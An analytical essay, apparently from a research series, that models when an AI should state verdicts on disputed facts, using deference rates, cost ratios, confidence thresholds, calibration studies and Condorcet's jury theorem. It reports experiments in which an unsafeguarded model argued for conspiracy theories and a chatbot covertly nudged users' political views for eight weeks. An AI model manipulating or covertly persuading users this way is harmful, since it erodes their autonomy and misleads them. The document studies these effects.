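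Even the ratio may not carry over to disputed facts. People who solve the bat-and-ball puzzle have usually considered 10 cents and seen why it fails, so they are hard to mislead. People who get it wrong can check the right answer with a little arithmetic once the AI supplies it. Users have neither advantage when they ask whether a food additive causes cancer, because they can't rerun the studies. This suggests that *F* should be closer to *H* for disputed facts. But Shaw and Nave planted the most tempting errors available, and an AI's ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot.

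Experiments on factual claims have produced ratios both above and below theirs. The accuracy figures from Si and colleagues' small experiment imply an *H* of 67% and an *F* of 29%, a ratio of 0.43, which suggests that participants were good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, initially found almost no sign that people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for or against it. Belief on a 100-point scale rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. About 91% of the theories were false, so people moved towards false beliefs at least as readily as towards true ones. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar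 results.

Then the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of arguing for a theory fell to 4.6 points, while the effect of arguing against one stayed at 11.0. People seemed much better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but mainly because the AI had stopped giving them false evidence. An AI that gives a wrong verdict by mistake probably falls between these two cases. It hasn't been told to invent evidence, but it may repeat false claims from its sources. In a real dispute, there may also be plenty of true evidence for the wrong side, which makes an honest error more convincing than an honest defence of a flat-earth theory.

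If we use the belief changes as stand-ins for *H* and *F*, the ratio ranges from about 0.4 to 1.1 across these experiments. For users who are right 62% of the time, the break-even accuracy is then between 40% and 65%. Recent models score above this range on claims that fact-checkers have settled, so users' trouble telling right verdicts from wrong ones is not, alone, a strong reason to withhold verdicts on such claims. It matters more for new disputes with little evidence, where the AI's accuracy could fall inside the range.

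A model with two answers also leaves out people who have no opinion. Marcoccia and colleagues let their 3,132 participants decline to answer, and had the AI give wrong advice. Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers and almost doubled people's confidence. Some of the harm therefore fell on people who had no right answer to begin with, and *F* doesn't count that harm. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made people decline more often, though still much less often than people without the AI.

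### An early fact-checker and later ones

In a 2023 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, fact-checks from a fairly accurate AI did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT 3.5 gave a definite verdict on 25 of the 40 headlines, and 21 of those verdicts (84%) were right. Among people who saw its fact-checks, the gap between belief in true and false headlines shrank by 4.5 points, which could be chance. Fact-checks by humans widened the gap by 18 points.

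The explanation seems to be that most of ChatGPT's right verdicts were on false headlines, where even human fact-checks had little effect on belief. The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by almost 16 points. ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, and its other 18 right verdicts were on false ones. It also called four true headlines false, and belief in those fell by about 13 points. Accuracy averaged over all verdicts can therefore be a poor guide to their effect on belief if people respond to some kinds of verdict more than to others.

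Newer systems, including the chatbot that He and colleagues tested, have done better. In three experiments that *Just the Facts* analyses together, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 13 to 17 points more than control conditions did. Format may explain part of the improvement, since these participants could question the AI, while DeVerna and colleagues' participants read a fixed text under each headline. The newer results show a higher *H*, but *F* remains above zero because wrong verdicts still mislead people.

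### What changes *H* and *F*

A change in presentation that multiplies *H* and *F* by the same factor changes the size of the effect but not its direction, whereas adding the same number of points to both can reverse it. Suppose users are right 60% of the time and *H* and *F* are 34% and 20%, the rates Berger and colleagues found. Adding 20 points to each raises the AI's break-even accuracy from 47% to 53%, because *F* grows proportionally more than *H*. An AI that is right half the time would go from correcting a net 8 users per thousand to misleading a net 12.

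#### Wording

The number of factual claims an AI makes may contribute more to over-reliance than confident wording, which is often blamed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in arguments about British policy. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion much better than such wording did.

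Making an AI less persuasive doesn't necessarily make people better at telling good advice from bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested several interventions meant to stop people from trusting a language model too much. They reduced over-reliance (lower *F*) but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people also tended to become less willing to accept good advice (lower *H*).

#### Explanations and sources

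An explanation could help users catch errors, or it could just give them more reasons to agree. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Long explanations full of claims therefore seem likely to raise both *H* and *F*.

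*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found this pattern with factual questions, where explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources and explanations that contradicted themselves reduced reliance on wrong answers. The finding about sources is more useful because developers can't reasonably add contradictions on purpose.

A preliminary study with 16 people suggests why sources help. Participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked its sources. In 4 other cases, participants checked the sources but still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer. Sources also tended to make people more confident, unless the links were broken or irrelevant. If most users see links but never open them, citations may raise *F* along with *H*.

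#### Trust and expertise

People who trust AI more follow it more, whether it is right or wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, someone one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. Across all three experiments, high trust widened the gap between people's accuracy when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong, as expected if trust raises both *H* and *F*.

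Reasoning ability had a more selective effect. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds of following a wrong answer. Part of this must reflect a higher *p*, since better reasoners solve more of the puzzles themselves, so they also have less to gain from the AI's right answers. *Knowing About Knowing* found that people who overestimated their own competence relied too little on AI advice. This may leave them worse off, because it lowers *H* without extra knowledge to make up for it.

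#### Partisanship

In experiments by He and colleagues, the chatbot's politics had little effect on whether people accepted its verdicts. DeVerna and colleagues likewise found little sign that the party a headline favoured mattered when everyone had to read the fact-check.

Partisanship may have more influence on which AI people ask. *Fact-check?* cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Grok's users leaned Republican and Perplexity's leaned Democratic. If people choose an AI they expect to match their views, and it does, they will disagree with its verdicts less often. *H* and *F* could then stay the same while the verdicts changed fewer minds in either direction.

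### Persuasion and verdicts that people ask for

Research on persuasion gives some idea of how large *d* could become. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, an AI or a human tried to persuade people to support a policy. The AI raised agreement by about 14 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about a non-political topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by about 8. Letting the debaters practise against the AI didn't close the gap, but forcing the AI to write at human length and speed did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

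Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different human groups. As an estimate of *d*, 48% is somewhat too high, because a few opponents would have changed their answer after any conversation. It was also measured just after a long, paid discussion. When the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Deference measured right after a conversation can therefore greatly overstate how many people still hold the adopted view months later.

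In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

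Eight weeks of covert nudging moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, on a yes-or-no version of the question, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. A more sensitive three-question scale detected a covert effect about a tenth the size of the open one. The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. Even among users who encountered an argument, Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The passing remarks naming the policy were short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

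Neither experiment measured deference to a requested verdict. The persuaders argued for a side assigned in advance, whereas an AI's verdict should depend on the evidence. The topics were also policy questions, which have no correct answer, so the results can't be used to estimate the difference between *H* and *F*. Finally, people who request a verdict want one, and all of them receive it, which removes the main obstacle to covert persuasion.

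That could make *d* higher for requested verdicts than for arguments people did not seek. People who chose to consult Shaw and Nave's chatbot adopted its answers at estimated rates of 59% and 85%, although the puzzles did not involve political loyalties. A short verdict also contains fewer claims than a 14-minute debate, which should make it less persuasive to someone who already holds a firm opinion. The 21-point shift may be the better guide for political facts that users feel strongly about, and the puzzle rates may be the better guide for unfamiliar claims.

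The covert result is a poor estimate of *d* for either kind of user, but it illustrates that a verdict affects only those who see it. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

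## Unequal costs and confidence thresholds

The break-even accuracies so far treat one misled user as cancelling out one corrected user. Many people who want AI systems to hold back on disputed facts would reject that exchange rate, because they think it is worse to talk someone out of a true belief than to leave someone else with a false one. The cost ratio, *k*, puts a number on how much worse. If *k* is 3, an AI has to correct three users to make up for misleading one. Stating a verdict then does better than withholding it when

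*a*/(1 − *a*) > *k* × (*F*/*H*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

In the food-additive example, users are right 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5, and they adopt right and wrong verdicts equally often. With *k* at 3, the AI needs odds of 3 × 1 × 1.5 = 4.5, or an accuracy of about 82%. It is right only 80% of the time, so it should now withhold its verdict, which reverses the earlier conclusion. Stating the verdict would correct an expected 160 users per thousand and mislead 60. Counting each misled user three times gives a loss of 180, which exceeds the gain of 160. Stating the verdict is still better than withholding it if *k* is below about 2.7.

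| Cost ratio *k* | Break-even accuracy, *F*/*H* = 1 | Break-even accuracy, *F*/*H* = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 47% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 3 | 82% | 73% |
| 10 | 94% | 90% |

The last column uses the adoption rates that Berger and colleagues found. Recent models are right about very roughly 70% to 90% of the claims that fact-checkers have settled. Someone who sets *k* at 1 would therefore want these models to answer, while someone who sets it at 10 would want them to withhold a verdict, even if they agree on every measurement.

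### Reasons for a cost ratio above 1

If all that matters is whether users' beliefs are true, *k* must be 1. Suppose a true belief about the additive is worth 10 points to a user and a false one is worth 2. Correcting a user then gains 8 points, and misleading one loses 8. Making false beliefs more harmful raises the gain and the loss equally, so the danger of misinformation is not in itself a reason to withhold verdicts.

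High stakes justify a higher *k* only if the harm of an error grows faster than the benefit of a right answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that the harm of an error depends on context, since a false statement about an elevator's capacity can do more damage than a made-up meaning for an acronym. But a true statement about the elevator's capacity is also worth more than the correct meaning of the acronym.

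One possible reason is that the two errors have different consequences. Someone who thinks a harmful additive is safe may get cancer, while someone who thinks a safe one is harmful gives up a few snacks. If the first mistake is four times as bad, a verdict of "safe" has a *k* of 4, because it prevents the minor mistake when it is right and causes the serious one when it is wrong. A verdict of "harmful" does the reverse, so its *k* is 1/4. If users are right 60% of the time in either case, the AI should be 86% confident before it says "safe", but only 27% confident before it says "harmful". Unequal consequences therefore justify more caution about one verdict and less about the other, not more caution about disputed questions in general. The 27% threshold also conflicts with honesty, because an honest AI can't call an additive harmful when it thinks the additive is probably safe. It could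 instead say that there is a 27% chance of harm.

Undecided users are another reason. Score a true belief as 1, a false belief as 0 and having no opinion as *v*. A right verdict gives an undecided user 1 − *v* and a wrong one takes away *v*, so *k*, the ratio of the loss to the gain, is *v*/(1 − *v*). Someone who avoids the additive until they know more might be three quarters as well off as someone who knows the truth, which makes *k* 3. For a voter who will have to guess in tomorrow's referendum, *v* is 0.5 and *k* is 1. For a patient who puts off an urgent treatment because they can't decide, *v* might be 0.2, which makes *k* 0.25. The condition for this group also doesn't include the users' odds, because right and wrong verdicts affect the same people. A *k* of 3 therefore requires an accuracy of 75% instead of 82%. Undecided users may be easy to influence, because access to an AI nearly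 eliminated "I don't know" answers in the film experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues.

Many people also believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, the AI is responsible for the false beliefs it creates but is only a bystander to the ones users already had. This is probably the most common motive for a high *k*. The argument is weaker here than in textbook cases because a bystander has no particular duty to the person in trouble, while an AI has been asked a question. A pharmacist who stays silent when a customer asks whether a dose is safe is not a mere bystander. The intuition also doesn't determine how large *k* should be. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent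 with any *k* above zero.

Errors may also damage later trust. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, assert that a single confident falsehood can outweigh dozens of correct predictions by eroding trust, though they did not measure this. Even a much smaller effect can matter. Suppose a wrong verdict about the additive misleads 300 users per thousand, and its discovery lowers deference from 50% to 49% on the next hundred questions. The AI's average gain then falls from 100 correct users per question to 98, a loss of 200 correct beliefs over the hundred questions. The total loss is 500 correct beliefs instead of 300, so *k* is about 1.7. But right verdicts that users later confirm may build trust, which lowers *k*. On many disputed questions, users never find out who was right. And if the AI is less accurate than users on some topic, they are better off trusting it less.

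People who argue for a high *k* can also overlook the users harmed when an AI withholds its verdict. If the AI gives no verdict on the additive, 400 users in a thousand go on believing something false, and a correct verdict would have put 200 of them right. Users rarely complain that a chatbot failed to correct an existing mistake, so these users are harder to notice than the misled ones, but they hold the same false belief. A user who doesn't know which group they belong to has a 16% chance that the verdict will correct them and a 6% chance that it will mislead them, so they should ask for it if all they want is to be right. A developer that sets *k* at 3 and withholds the verdict is putting its own record ahead of its users' chances of being right.

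A ratio somewhat above 1 seems reasonable where people lose little by staying undecided, or where errors will be discovered and make people trust the AI less than it deserves. None of these reasons seems to support a ratio of 3 or more for every disputed question.

### Deciding question by question

Even when *k* is high, an AI can state the verdicts it is confident enough about and withhold the rest. The theory comes from work on machines that classify things, such as printed characters, and can reject a smudged character instead of guessing. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for when to reject. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates the rule for two possible answers. The machine rejects if the probability of the likelier answer is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an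 error is compared with a rejection.

If an error costs 10 and a rejection costs 2, answering with confidence *q* has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − *q*). This is less than 2 when *q* is above 80%, so 80% is the threshold. No other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of cases. A machine that answered one case at 70% confidence and rejected another at 85% would make fewer errors on average if it rejected the first and answered the second.

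A result in Hellman and Raviv also gives an upper limit on how often the rule leads to silence. With a threshold of 75%, every case the machine rejects has more than a 25% chance of error. If the machine would err on 10% of cases when forced to answer every case, it can reject at most 40% of cases (10 divided by 25). An accurate AI with well-calibrated confidence would therefore answer most questions under a fairly strict rule.

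Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed using the same idea to score tests of AI. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At confidence *q* the expected score from answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

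which is above zero exactly when *q* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Giving credit of *t* for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

For verdicts on disputed questions, this penalty has to equal the whole right-hand side of the break-even condition. If *k* is 3 and users are right 60% of the time, the penalty should be 4.5, which gives the 82% threshold. A penalty of 3, based on the cost ratio alone, would lower the threshold to 75% and allow some verdicts that do more harm than good.

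Suppose people ask an AI about five additives, and its confidence in each verdict matches the probability that the verdict is correct. As before, 600 in a thousand users would be right without a verdict, and half of those who disagree with a verdict adopt it. The table gives expected numbers per thousand users.

| Additive | Confidence | Users corrected | Users misled | Net effect, *k* = 1 | Net effect, *k* = 3 |
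|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 190 | 15 | +175 | +145 |
| B | 90% | 180 | 30 | +150 | +90 |
| C | 85% | 170 | 45 | +125 | +35 |
| D | 70% | 140 | 90 | +50 | −130 |
| E | 55% | 110 | 135 | −25 | −295 |
| All five | 79% on average | 790 | 315 | +475 | −155 |

With *k* at 3, always stating a verdict scores −155, never stating one scores 0, and stating one only above 82% scores 270. A developer who looked only at the average accuracy of 79% would withhold all five verdicts and score 0 instead of 270. With *k* at 1, the threshold is 60%, and withholding the verdict on additive E raises the total only from 475 to 500. The more someone worries about misleading people, the more a threshold improves on always stating a verdict.

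### Whether models' confidence is good enough

A threshold needs calibrated confidence, meaning that verdicts given at 85% are right about 85% of the time. If the AI overestimated its chance of being right about additive D as 85%, it would state that verdict too, and the total would fall from 270 to 140. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Confidence also has to differ between questions. An AI that reported 79% for all five additives would be calibrated, but no threshold could separate the good verdicts from the bad ones.

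Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested how models decide to abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 trivia questions with four options each, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. They measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. These probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers rescaled them using another 1,000 questions. After that, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time.

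When allowed to abstain, GPT-4o did so on 57% of the questions. Its confidence predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or the availability of relevant information did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. To test whether confidence caused the behaviour, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model, Gemma 3. Adding a pattern typical of low confidence raised its abstention rate to 66.5%, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it to 7%.

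GPT-4o still made poor use of its confidence. Abstaining on more than half the questions raised its accuracy on the rest only from 64% to 69%. By a rough calculation, over 90% of its answers would have been right if it had answered the same number of questions but chosen the ones where it was most confident. It also followed explicit thresholds loosely. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time even when its instructions set the threshold at 46%. With a model like this one, a developer would probably do better to measure its confidence and apply the threshold in separate software than to ask the model to apply it.

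Other models have the opposite fault and answer too often. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty. When an error loses 100 points, answering makes sense only above 99% confidence. The two studies used different models, questions and instructions, and Kumaran and colleagues found that instructions alone can greatly affect how often a model abstains. A prompt that often made GPT-4o abstain had almost no effect on Gemma 3 until they rephrased it.

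Training may explain why models tend to guess rather than abstain. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better on them by always guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave 20.6% right answers and 76.8% wrong ones. GPT-5-mini gave 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest, but it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy alone. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that changing the rewards changes how models behave. When they trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1 for errors, its wrong answers fell from about 15% to under 2%, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

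Larger models respond to stated penalties, though not enough. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions along with the scoring rule. The models nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time. It helped to have the model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When GPT-5 did this without being told the scoring rule, its right answers fell from 49% to 42% of the total, but its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%.

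Newer models are better at withholding. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual knowledge, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The published figures for two models imply roughly these results per hundred questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
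| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Claude answers more questions correctly, but Gemini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. A model that gets 5% of questions wrong and abstains on over a third already does much of what a threshold rule requires.

### Calibration on disputed topics

All of these tests use questions with undisputed answers, and calibration on trivia may not carry over to disputes. Kumaran and colleagues needed a thousand similar questions with known answers to rescale GPT-4o's confidence, and nobody has such a set for unresolved disputes. Developers could use old disputes that evidence has since settled, but those may have been easier than the ones that remain unresolved.

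Checks based on repeated answers also work less well if a model makes the same mistake every time, which is likely when a false claim is common in its training data. Kalai and colleagues note that models can reproduce errors from their training text, although later training removes some common misconceptions.

Calibration also depends on which claims people ask about. GPT-5.4 mini was much better at recognising PolitiFact's false claims than its true ones. Because most claims in that collection were false, the model's "false" verdicts were right about 95% of the time and its "true" verdicts only about 39%. If users asked about true and false claims equally often, those figures would be 66% and 87%. Confidence figures tuned on the collection would therefore be badly off for those users, and a threshold applied to them would select the wrong verdicts to state.

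An average can hide political differences too. Suppose an AI gives verdicts with 80% confidence and 80% of them are right, but it is right on 90% of those that favour one party and 70% of those that favour the other. The AI is calibrated overall, but with a 75% threshold it states verdicts favouring the second party that it should withhold. Testing calibration separately for each party would reveal this, provided both sides accept the answer key.

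The evidence supports using confidence thresholds when the facts are settled but people still dispute them, and the AI can find good sources. For new disputes with thin evidence, it would be rash to assume that an AI reporting 85% confidence is right 85% of the time, especially since the models in *Polistemics* handled inconclusive evidence badly.

### Stating a probability

An AI could also report its confidence, such as a 15% chance that an additive is harmful, and leave the decision to the user. It then doesn't need to decide for everyone how much worse one mistake is than the other. If eating a harmful additive would be ten times as bad for one user as needlessly avoiding a safe one, the expected loss is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 from eating it and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 from avoiding it, so this user should avoid it. If it would be only twice as bad for another user, the expected loss from eating it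 falls to 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, so that user should eat it. A verdict of "safe" would probably be true, but it would be bad advice for the first user.

Stating a probability only works if the number is accurate and people use it. Kumaran and colleagues cite studies in which models' stated confidence was often much too high, even though their internal confidence can be informative. A developer would have to base the number on the internal measure or on the AI's past record with similar questions. Some users may ignore the number or round it, so that 85% becomes "yes" and 55% becomes "nobody knows". For them, a stated probability has much the same effect as a verdict or a refusal. Probabilities can also sound odd in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. This is less of a problem for yes-or-no questions, because people are used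 to hearing that something is likely or has a 70% chance.

### Why more information can do harm

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower the expected utility of someone who weighs it correctly. Suppose a person must choose among several options and may first receive one of several messages. After any message, they can still pick the option they would have chosen without it. They switch only if another option now has a higher expected utility, so for each message their best choice is at least as good as the original one. Averaging over the messages gives

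average over messages of (best expected utility after the message) ≥ best expected utility without a message

The two sides are equal if no message would improve the choice. Otherwise, the information helps.

Suppose a user is 60% sure that an additive is safe, and their confidence is accurate. An AI that is right 80% of the time says the additive is harmful. The odds that it is safe fall from 1.5 to 1.5/4, or a probability of 27%, so the user should switch. A user who follows this AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI were right only 55% of the time, its verdict would lower the probability of safety only to about 55%. The user should then keep their answer, and would still be right 60% of the time.

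Yet if half of the users who disagree with this weaker AI adopt its verdict, users' overall accuracy falls from 60% to 57.5%. The users who switch treat the AI as more reliable than it is, which breaks the assumption that users weigh its verdict correctly. Shaw and Nave's participants seem to have made the same mistake, since access to a chatbot made them more confident even though about half its answers were wrong.

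This narrows the case for withholding verdicts. If verdicts do harm on average because users give them too much weight, the AI could remove the harm and still give its verdict by telling users how often it is right on such questions. That works only if the figure is accurate and users believe it and act on it. An AI that is right 55% of the time but claims 85% would mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from that claim.

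The theorem also assumes that receiving information has no drawbacks, which is false if reading it takes time or if a quick verdict stops someone from looking at better evidence. The guarantee holds only on average, so a perfectly rational user will sometimes give up a true belief because of a wrong verdict. The theorem also concerns one person deciding alone, so it doesn't guarantee that a group will decide better when all its members hear the same verdict.

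## What changes when one AI reaches a whole population

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat the number of people their models talk to as a further reason for care. Because Claude talks to so many people, Askell and colleagues warn that nudging users towards its own views could have an "outsized effect", although they still let it call some things false. They want Claude to favour answers that help people weigh evidence, because they fear that people will depend too much on AI and that opinions will become too alike. They also don't think that saying less is automatically safer, and describe the risk of too much caution as "just as real to us" as the risk of harm or dishonesty.

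OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids using the company's models to manipulate people on a large scale, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. Under its principle "Seek the truth together", models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 and made human agency one of its five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. Human agency could count for or against stating a verdict, because a correct verdict helps a user understand the matter, but a habit of accepting verdicts might weaken the user's own judgment.

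OpenAI wrote of "hundreds of millions of users" in October 2025. The audience for a verdict on any one dispute is much smaller, since only about 6% of the American conversations with Claude that Anthropic analysed touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

### Multiplying by the number of users

The simplest model gives the companies' argument little support. If one user gains *d* × (*a* − *p*) on average, then *N* users gain

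*N* × *d* × (*a* − *p*)

and *N* can't change the sign. Suppose 10 million people ask whether the food additive causes cancer. With the same figures as before (*a* = 0.8, *p* = 0.6, *d* = 0.5), stating the verdict adds an expected 1 million correct beliefs. If the AI were right only 55% of the time, it would remove 250,000. A doctor who gave the same advice to ten patients, with the same accuracy and the same deference, would add one correct belief or remove a quarter of one. If the doctor should answer, so should the AI.

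OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly treats reach as a benefit because more people can use AI for problems in areas such as health and education.

The more users an AI has, the more effort its developer should put into measuring its accuracy. Testing it on a thousand disputed questions takes the same work whether it has ten users or ten million, but the harm from wrongly believing that *a* is above *p* grows with the number of users. A developer may also give rare, very large errors more weight than an expected-value calculation would, which would be a separate reason for caution.

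Multiplying the value of correcting one person's belief by the number of people reached means assuming that the millionth correction is worth as much as the first. That is reasonable when people act on the belief individually, for instance by deciding what to eat. It fails when they decide something together, because raising the share who are right from 49% to 51% can change the result of a vote, while raising it from 70% to 80% does not.

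### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a town votes on whether to ban the additive, and everyone votes based on whether they believe it causes cancer. Majority accuracy, the probability that more than half of the voters are right, now matters to the town.

The basic result, published in 1785 by the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet, is that under certain assumptions the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as an odd-numbered group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists these assumptions, which are that everyone picks one of two options, all voters are equally accurate, each is right more often than not, and no vote depends on another or on an outside influence.

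If voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. In the group of 101, about 61 voters are right on average, and chance usually moves that number by about five in either direction. The majority is wrong only if the number falls more than ten below average. In a town of 10,000, chance moves the result by only about half a percentage point, so the majority is practically never wrong.

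The same arithmetic works against voters who are usually wrong. If each is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

### One adviser for all the voters

Long before chatbots, researchers asked what happens to Condorcet's result if voters listen to the same opinion leader. In the standard model, each voter copies the leader's choice with a fixed probability and otherwise follows their own judgment. Copying changes a vote only when the voter would have disagreed with the leader, so this probability is the same as deference, *d*. Boland, Proschan and Tong assumed in 1989 that the leader was as accurate as the voters, according to Karge. Goodin and Spiekermann later let the leader's accuracy differ and worked out how much influence the leader needs for the result to fail.

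The threshold follows from the expected share of voters who are right after hearing the AI's verdict:

- if the AI is right, *p* + *d*(1 − *p*)
- if the AI is wrong, *p*(1 − *d*)

When *p* is above one half, a right verdict only enlarges a majority that was already correct. A wrong verdict leaves the majority correct as long as *p*(1 − *d*) is above one half, which means

*d* < 1 − 1/(2*p*)

Below this threshold, a very large group of independent voters outvotes the AI whenever it is wrong, so majority accuracy stays near 100%. Above it, the majority is right exactly when the AI is right, so majority accuracy falls to the AI's accuracy, *a*.

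| Baseline accuracy *p* | Deference at which a wrong AI wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 44% |

In the additive example, deference is 50%, far above the 17% threshold. Stating the verdict raises each voter's chance of being right from 60% to 70%, but lowers the chance of a correct referendum result from almost 100% to 80%. The town gains an expected 100 correct beliefs per thousand voters, so it does better without the verdict if a correct result is worth more than 500 correct beliefs per thousand voters (100 divided by the 0.2 drop in probability).

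If voters are usually wrong, the verdict can only help, because a very large group almost always decides wrongly without it. A wrong verdict changes nothing, while a right one produces a correct majority if *d* is above (½ − *p*)/(1 − *p*). This threshold is about 9% for voters who are right 45% of the time. It is 22% for the question of how many climate scientists agree that humans cause global warming, where *p* was about 36%.

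Smaller groups show the same effects less sharply. The table gives two examples with 101 independent voters and deference of 30%.

| | *p* = 60%, *a* = 90% | *p* = 45%, *a* = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy without the verdict | 60% | 45% |
| Individual accuracy with it | 69% | 55.5% |
| Majority accuracy without the verdict | 98% | 16% |
| Majority accuracy with it | 90.5% | 79% |

In the left-hand example, when the AI's verdict is right, the expected share of correct voters is 72%, and the majority is almost certainly right. When the verdict is wrong, the expected share is 42%, and the majority is right only about 5% of the time. Majority accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 5%, or 90.5%. The AI in this example is much more accurate than any voter and makes each voter more accurate, but it makes the majority vote less reliable.

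The advice is good, and the harm comes from everyone sharing one adviser. If each of the 101 voters had a separate adviser that was right 90% of the time, independently of the others, individual accuracy would again be 69%, but majority accuracy would be above 99.9%. The philosopher David Estlund argued in 1994 that deference to opinion leaders can, under certain conditions, make individuals more accurate without making their votes dependent, and so make the group more accurate too. Having separate advisers is one way to meet such conditions, but relying on a single chatbot that gives everyone the same answer is not.

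### Why better advice can make a worse vote

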